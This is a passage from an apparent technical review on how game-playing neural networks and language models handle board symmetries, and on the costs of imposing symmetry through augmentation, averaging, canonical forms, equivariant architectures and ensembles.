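Razlighi and colleagues also trained their models on billiards, where simulated layouts have no obvious left or right bias. Mirroring the table did not lower the models' success rates. Going by the first step, the image model potted the ball in 28.0% of the original layouts and 28.2% of the mirrored ones, and the video model in 47.9% and 49.1%. If image and video models generally struggled with mirrored pictures, the problem should have appeared in billiards too.

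The image model is less accurate on unfamiliar positions even in their normal orientation. When the nearest training position differed on 13 to 16 squares, the model's accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 56.0% overall. The small drop in accuracy on mirrored boards could therefore be due to unfamiliarity rather than any special difficulty with reflection.

Hu and colleagues similarly suspect that the language models fail on the half turn because they have learned FEN strings in their usual form, which lists Black's home ranks first and White's last. They also suggest that the half turn is hard because it changes the string more than mirroring does, reversing the order of the ranks as well as the order of the squares within each rank.

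The colour swap helps separate these two ideas. It reverses the order of the ranks and switches the case of every piece letter, so it also alters the string drastically. But White's pieces remain at White's end of the board, and the new string looks like ordinary chess. For all six models, the colour swap produced far more consistent pairs than the half turn, which suggests that an unfamiliar arrangement matters more than the number of changed characters. The comparison is imperfect because the colour-swap positions still had their pawns.

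Only three of the six language models handled the colour swap better than the mirror, although all six would be expected to if rarity were the only factor. The colour swap also requires the model to reverse the sign of its score, and Claude's two scores of −450 show how this can go wrong.

Giving the models the same half-turned positions as lists of pieces and squares would test the role of FEN more directly. Hu and colleagues compared the two formats only on opening positions, where most models gave consistent scores. If the models misread half-turned boards because the FEN strings are unusual, a list that places the white king on d8 should remove many of the false reports of extra kings. The list shouldn't help much if the errors instead come from a learned association between White's king and White's end of the board.

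### The training objective

Differences in the training objective are harder to assess. None of the objectives described for these systems rewards a model for treating mirrored boards alike. The image model learned to reproduce pictures of correct moves, and the fine-tuned language models learned to write the moves as text. The commercial models scored positions without further chess training for this task.

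The task may affect the results more than the training objective does. A puzzle has one clearly best move, and a model can find it in both orientations even if it is poor at judging who is winning. A numerical score exposes every error in that judgement, and the model must also keep track of which side the score refers to. Asking the commercial models for moves, or the fine-tuned ones for scores, would show how much of the difference between them comes from the task.

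## Ways to impose symmetry and what they cost

The models discussed so far had to learn any symmetry from their training data. A designer who already knows a game's symmetries can instead impose them in four main ways.

| Method | What the designer changes | Network runs per prediction | Exactly equivariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | The training data | 1 | No |
| Symmetry averaging | How the finished model runs | 4 for Othello transcripts, up to 8 for boards | Yes |
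| Canonical form | The model's input and output | 1 | Yes, with care over symmetric positions |
| Equivariant architecture | The network's weights | 1, often slower | Yes |

All four methods need a correct list of symmetries, which depends on the input format. A model that reads Othello transcripts can use only four of the eight symmetries of the rules, because the other four change the starting position. A model that reads Othello boards can use all eight.

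### Augmentation

The designer can augment transcripts by picking one of the four symmetries at random each time a game comes up in training and replacing every move with its image. A game that begins C5, C4 will begin F4, F5 about a quarter of the time. For a board model, the designer picks one of eight symmetries and transforms the board and the target move together, but leaves any target value unchanged.

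Augmentation evens out any preference in the data among symmetric versions of a game. In the invented archive where 97% of games begin with one opening and 1% with each of the other three, each opening accounts for (0.97 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 25% of games after augmentation. The best possible model of the augmented data is equivariant on every input the data cover.

Augmentation guarantees that the training data is symmetric, but a real network trained on it can still make different errors in different orientations. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* warns that this is a particular risk on inputs unlike the training data.

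The best evidence on how augmentation affects play comes from Othello. Liskowski and colleagues trained convolutional networks to predict human moves, with and without the seven rotations and reflections of each board. They tested the networks on boards in their original orientation and had them play 13 earlier programs that look one move ahead.

| Convolutional layers | Moves predicted, plain data | Moves predicted, augmented | Winning rate, plain data | Winning rate, augmented |
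|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.1% | 56.9% | 77.9% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 58.7% | 84.6% | 89.0% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 60.1% | 85.4% | 91.8% |

The comparison has two flaws. The augmented networks trained on 434,400 batches and the others on 171,600, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The paper also doesn't say whether the augmented training data excluded copies of the test boards. If it didn't, nearly every test board had at least one copy in the training data. That overlap would probably have added a point of accuracy at most, because the networks typically did only about a point better on boards they had trained on than on new ones. The overlap matters less for the winning rates, which come from new games.

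*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (September 2026) also used augmentation, in Othello and in Go on a 9×9 board. The training procedure applied one of the eight symmetries, chosen at random, to each board and left the target unchanged, because the networks learned only values. The study didn't include networks trained without augmentation for comparison.

### Symmetry averaging

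Averaging, which lowers the expected loss when the data are symmetric, leaves training alone and changes how the finished model runs. For any model f and a position or transcript s, the averaged prediction is

f̄(s) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹·f(g·s),

where the sum runs over the symmetries g in the group G, and g⁻¹ turns each answer back. A value needs no turning back.

Suppose Black opens an Othello game with C5, and White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. We run the model on all four versions of the transcript. The probabilities below are made up, and each is listed next to the move the model gave it to.

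| Transcript given to the model | Move that corresponds to C4 | To C6 | To E6 | All illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 (identity) | C4: 0.50 | C6: 0.30 | E6: 0.18 | 0.02 |
| F4 (half turn) | F5: 0.40 | F3: 0.34 | D3: 0.24 | 0.02 |
| E3 (reflection in A1–H8) | D3: 0.30 | F3: 0.46 | F5: 0.20 | 0.04 |
| D6 (reflection in A8–H1) | E6: 0.20 | C6: 0.34 | C4: 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

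The unaveraged model ranks C4 highest in the first two orientations, C6 in the third and E6 in the fourth. The averaged model ranks C6 highest by a narrow margin. If Black had opened with F4 instead, the same four runs would have produced the same four averages, and the averaged model would have ranked F3, the half-turn image of C6, highest.

The result is exactly equivariant however bad the original model is, but each prediction takes four runs, or as many as eight with a board model. An Othello program that looks one move ahead and evaluates about ten resulting positions would need about 80 runs per move instead of 10. It could use the same time to search deeper.

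*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* averaged the network's outputs over symmetric versions of the board in Connect Four and Hex. This only doubles the number of network evaluations, because each game has just one symmetry besides the identity that doesn't exchange colours. The program averaged the two values and, where there was a policy, the two policies after mapping one back to the original orientation. The study didn't compare averaging with augmentation in the same game, so it can't show which works better.

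AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program before AlphaZero, used a form of averaging that needs only one network run per position. According to the AlphaZero paper, AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight versions of each position, and during its tree search it transformed each position by a randomly chosen symmetry before passing it to the network. A single evaluation can still depend on the orientation, but a search combines many evaluations, so errors tied to particular orientations partly cancel.

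DeepMind dropped both techniques in AlphaZero because it wanted one algorithm for Go, chess and shogi, and the rules of chess and shogi don't have all eight symmetries.

### Canonical form

Using a canonical form requires only one run of the model. The program converts each input to a fixed representative of its orbit, runs the model on that, and converts the answer back.

This is easy with Othello transcripts because the opening move determines the orientation. The program relabels every game so that it begins with C5. If it receives F4, F5, it applies the half turn to get C5, C4. If the model then recommends C3, the program applies the half turn again and plays F6. Training games must be relabeled the same way, so the network is trained and run only on games that open with C5.

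The program can write out all eight versions of a board as strings and keep the one that sorts first, which is how Nagar and Tan labelled their tic-tac-toe orbits. But one new piece can change which version sorts first, so the network may receive two consecutive positions of a game in different orientations. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* mentions another option, which is to train a separate network to choose the orientation.

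Positions that are themselves symmetric need extra care. Take a tic-tac-toe board with a lone X in the top-right corner, and suppose the canonical version has the X in the top-left. Both an anticlockwise quarter turn and a left-right reflection convert the first board into the second. Now suppose that on the canonical board the model gives the top edge square a probability of 0.3 and the left edge square 0.1:

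| How the program converts the answer back | Top edge | Right edge |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the quarter turn | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Undoing the reflection | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.2 | 0.2 |

When several symmetries lead to the canonical board, the answer depends on an arbitrary choice among them unless the program averages over them all. Averaging takes no extra runs, because these symmetries all produce the same input. On the empty board, the program would average eight relabellings of one output, and the four corners would get equal probabilities.

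In chess, Leela's transformer networks use a canonical form for the colour swap. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) points out that they don't need to learn the symmetry between White and Black because the input encoding already contains it. According to *UniMaia* (2026), which builds on these networks, the input consists of 112 grids, and the side to move always plays from the bottom of the board. One grid records whether Black is to move, so a network could still treat the colours slightly differently. But a position and its colour-swapped version have nearly identical inputs, which fits Leela's very consistent scores under the swap. Liskowski and colleagues likewise recoloured their Othello boards so that the player to move was always Black.

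An engine could do the same for more symmetries. In positions without castling rights, it could mirror the board whenever the mover's king stands on the left half. If there are also no pawns, it could use all eight rotations and reflections.

### Equivariant architectures

The last method builds the symmetry into the weights. In a transcript transformer, this means choosing an orthogonal matrix R that does to the activations what the symmetry g does to the moves. The designer enforces three conditions that an ordinary transformer would have to learn. The embedding e(a) of each move a must satisfy e(g·a) = R e(a), its output weights u(a) must satisfy u(g·a) = R u(a), and multiplying by R before any layer must give the same result as multiplying after it. R must also leave the position encodings unchanged, because a board symmetry keeps the moves in the same order.

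Together these conditions give h(g·x) = R h(x) for the final activations, so the score of the transformed move is

u(g·a)ᵀ h(g·x) = u(a)ᵀ RᵀR h(x) = u(a)ᵀ h(x)

R is orthogonal, so RᵀR is the identity. Every move therefore has the same score, and so the same probability, as its image in the transformed game.

Othello-GPT's 512 activations could meet these conditions if we divided them into four blocks of 128 and let each symmetry rearrange the blocks. If the embedding of C5 consists of the blocks (p, q, r, s), the other three openings must have these embeddings:

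| Move | Symmetry that C5 undergoes | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| C5 | Identity | (p, q, r, s) |
| F4 | Half turn | (q, p, s, r) |
| E3 | Reflection in A1–H8 | (r, s, p, q) |
| D6 | Reflection in A8–H1 | (s, r, q, p) |

Training on a game that contains C5 now changes the embeddings of all four moves. A square on a diagonal is its own image under one reflection, which restricts its embedding further. For example, A1's embedding must have the form (p, q, p, q), and H8's is then (q, p, q, p).

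Together, the 60 embeddings contain 7,680 free numbers instead of 30,720. The matrices inside the layers also keep a quarter of their free weights, so an equivariant Othello-GPT of the same width would have roughly 6 million free weights instead of 25 million. It would still do about as many multiplications, because each free weight appears in four places.

The condition is different for a transformer with one token per square, such as Leela's. There the symmetry moves the tokens without changing the pieces they describe. The network already applies the same weights to every square, so the difficulty is in how it represents their positions. If the attention from square i to square j includes a learned term b(i, j), equivariance requires b(g·i, g·j) = b(i, j) for each symmetry g. A table of 4,096 such terms would have 2,048 free entries under the left-right mirror alone and 528 under all eight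 symmetries.

Leela's input nearly meets this requirement. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), each square comes with a list of 64 numbers that marks the squares some piece could reach from it in one move. These lists have all eight symmetries of the board, since queens and knights move alike in every direction. But the network combines the lists using learned weights that are not tied to each other, so it can still treat mirrored squares in unrelated ways.

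Tying the weights may also make the network too inflexible to play well. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) compares three ways of representing position in attention and finds that playing strength depends heavily on having a sufficiently expressive one. A chess network has to represent direction, because pawns move only forwards. Tying all eight orientations together in the position representation would remove that information.

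### Equivariant networks for checkers

Carroll and Joeran Beel built equivariant convolutional networks that predict moves in checkers. Their method starts with two copies of the board. It applies each layer twice, once to the features as they are and once to the reflected features with the copies exchanged, then reflects the second result back. Reflecting the board therefore reflects the features at every layer and exchanges the two copies. A final step arranges the outputs so that the reflection also turns a north-east move into a north-west move.

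The networks were trained on almost a million positions from 22,000 tournament games. At every size tested, the equivariant networks predicted unseen moves more accurately than ordinary networks with similar numbers of weights. The equivariant networks also overfitted slightly less.

In Carroll's dissertation, equivariant networks took 20% to 80% longer to train than ordinary networks with the same number of weights, and 20% to 50% longer than ordinary networks that reached the same accuracy. The extra work grows in proportion to the number of symmetries. On random inputs, transforming the input gave the same result as transforming the output, to within 10⁻¹³.

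Neither text mentions that a left-right reflection of an 8×8 board sends every dark square to a light one. Checkers uses only the dark squares, so a mirrored position puts every piece where no piece can stand. Mirrored inputs therefore never occur in the data, which makes the networks' equivariance extrinsic in Wang and colleagues' terms.

The gain in accuracy must then come from something other than matching whole positions, most likely from local patterns. A capture towards the north-east is the mirror image of a capture towards the north-west, and a convolutional network can detect a pattern anywhere on the board, so it can use the mirrored version one column over. The symmetry therefore helps even though the game as a whole doesn't have it.

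A network can be equivariant and still predict moves poorly. Carroll also tried a network that received the board as a graph, with squares as nodes and links between neighbouring squares. Equivalent boards produce the same graph, so the network was automatically equivariant. It predicted only about 5.3% of moves, fewer than a program that chose legal moves at random. Carroll suggests that it couldn't determine what lay two squares away along a diagonal, which a player has to know to make a capture.

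### Ensembles that become equivariant

Augmentation gives a stronger guarantee for the average prediction of many networks, each trained from different random starting weights. The average can be equivariant even if no single network is.

*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* proves that the average prediction of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is equivariant at every moment of training and on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. The proof assumes a finite group of symmetries, training on every transformed copy of every example, and a squared-error loss.

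*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* removes the assumption of infinite width. It also allows ordinary stochastic gradient descent with one random transformation per example, which is how people usually augment data. The result still requires that the symmetry not change the distribution of the starting weights, and that the architecture be able to represent the transformed version of any network it can represent.

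An Othello transcript network with independent random starting weights meets both conditions. Each possible network therefore stays as likely throughout training as its half-turn twin, the same network with every move relabelled. Any bias towards a move over its half-turn counterpart cancels when the networks' outputs are averaged. This requires symmetric data, which augmentation supplies even when one opening is more common in the original games.

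The theorem concerns the average over all possible starting weights, which a finite ensemble only approximates. The paper also tested its ensembles of 1,000 digit classifiers on pictures of objects and animals, which were unlike their training data. The ensemble that met both conditions gave the same answer in 3.89 of the 4 orientations on average. An ensemble that met neither condition, because its filters had a lopsided shape, averaged 3.66.

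Equivariance says nothing about quality here either. The theorem already holds before training starts, when every member of the ensemble is guessing.

For a board game with few symmetries, an ensemble is an inefficient way to get equivariance. Four Othello networks take as much compute to run as one network averaged over the four symmetries, but they take four times as long to train and are only approximately equivariant. One advantage of an ensemble is that disagreement between its members indicates how uncertain a prediction is. Liskowski and colleagues averaged ten networks trained on augmented Othello data. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 64.0%, but prediction took about ten times as long and the average winning rate didn't improve.

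A single network may do better than these theorems suggest. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2025) shows that augmentation can make the trained model itself equivariant when combined with regularisation, which adds a penalty to the training loss.

### When the symmetry is wrong

Imposing a symmetry that the game doesn't have can make a model predict illegal moves. If someone trains an Othello model with a start-of-game token and augments the transcripts with all eight symmetries of the rules, half of the resulting games begin with an illegal move. The model that best fits these data spreads its first-move probability over eight squares, only four of which are legal openings. An exactly equivariant architecture or an average over all eight symmetries would force the same result. A model that takes the board as input avoids this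 problem, because the rules for placing and flipping discs still apply on a rotated or reflected board.

Castling causes a similar problem in chess. Suppose White's position is worth 0.3 because White can still castle, and the mirrored position is worth 0.1 because a king on d1 cannot castle. Averaging a perfect model's outputs over the two positions would give 0.2, which is wrong for both. Leela's input has separate grids for castling on each side, so a designer could apply the mirror only when all of those grids are empty.

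A symmetry of the game can also be wrong for the task. *UniMaia* aims at human-like chess, and people have habits that the rules don't require. In the invented Othello archive, averaging made a perfect predictor of human openings much worse. A designer who wants to predict human moves could impose symmetry only after the customary opening, though later moves may also reflect habit.

### Whether scale makes it unnecessary

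The more general objection is that a large enough model with enough data will learn whatever symmetry it needs. AlphaZero, the best-known example from games, did not use symmetry in Go and won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

That result doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry. AlphaZero trained on about 21 million games of Go and that version of AlphaGo Zero on about 5 million, so the extra games may have replaced much of what the eightfold augmentation provided. Someone who trains on a fixed archive of human games has more to gain from the seven extra copies of each position, because they can't use more computing power to generate new games as self-play programs can.

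The success of AlphaFold 3, which Nordenfors and Flinth cite, supports learning symmetry from augmented data instead of building it into the architecture. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, which have no preferred orientation, so symmetry matters a great deal. But augmentation also imposes symmetry, through the training data, so AlphaFold 3 is evidence against building symmetry into the architecture, not against imposing it at all.

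The Othello and checkers studies show little sign that the benefit of imposing symmetry fades as networks grow. Augmentation improved Liskowski and colleagues' predictions by 1.8 points with four convolutional layers and by 2.0 with eight, and Carroll's equivariant networks kept their lead up to the largest size tested. These networks were tiny by current standards, so the trend could change at larger sizes. The six commercial language models in Hu and colleagues' chess tests were far larger and still failed on boards rotated 180 degrees, but they had probably seen few such boards in training. Scale can replace built-in symmetry only if the extra data cover the orientations that matter, and augmentation is an easy way to ensure that.
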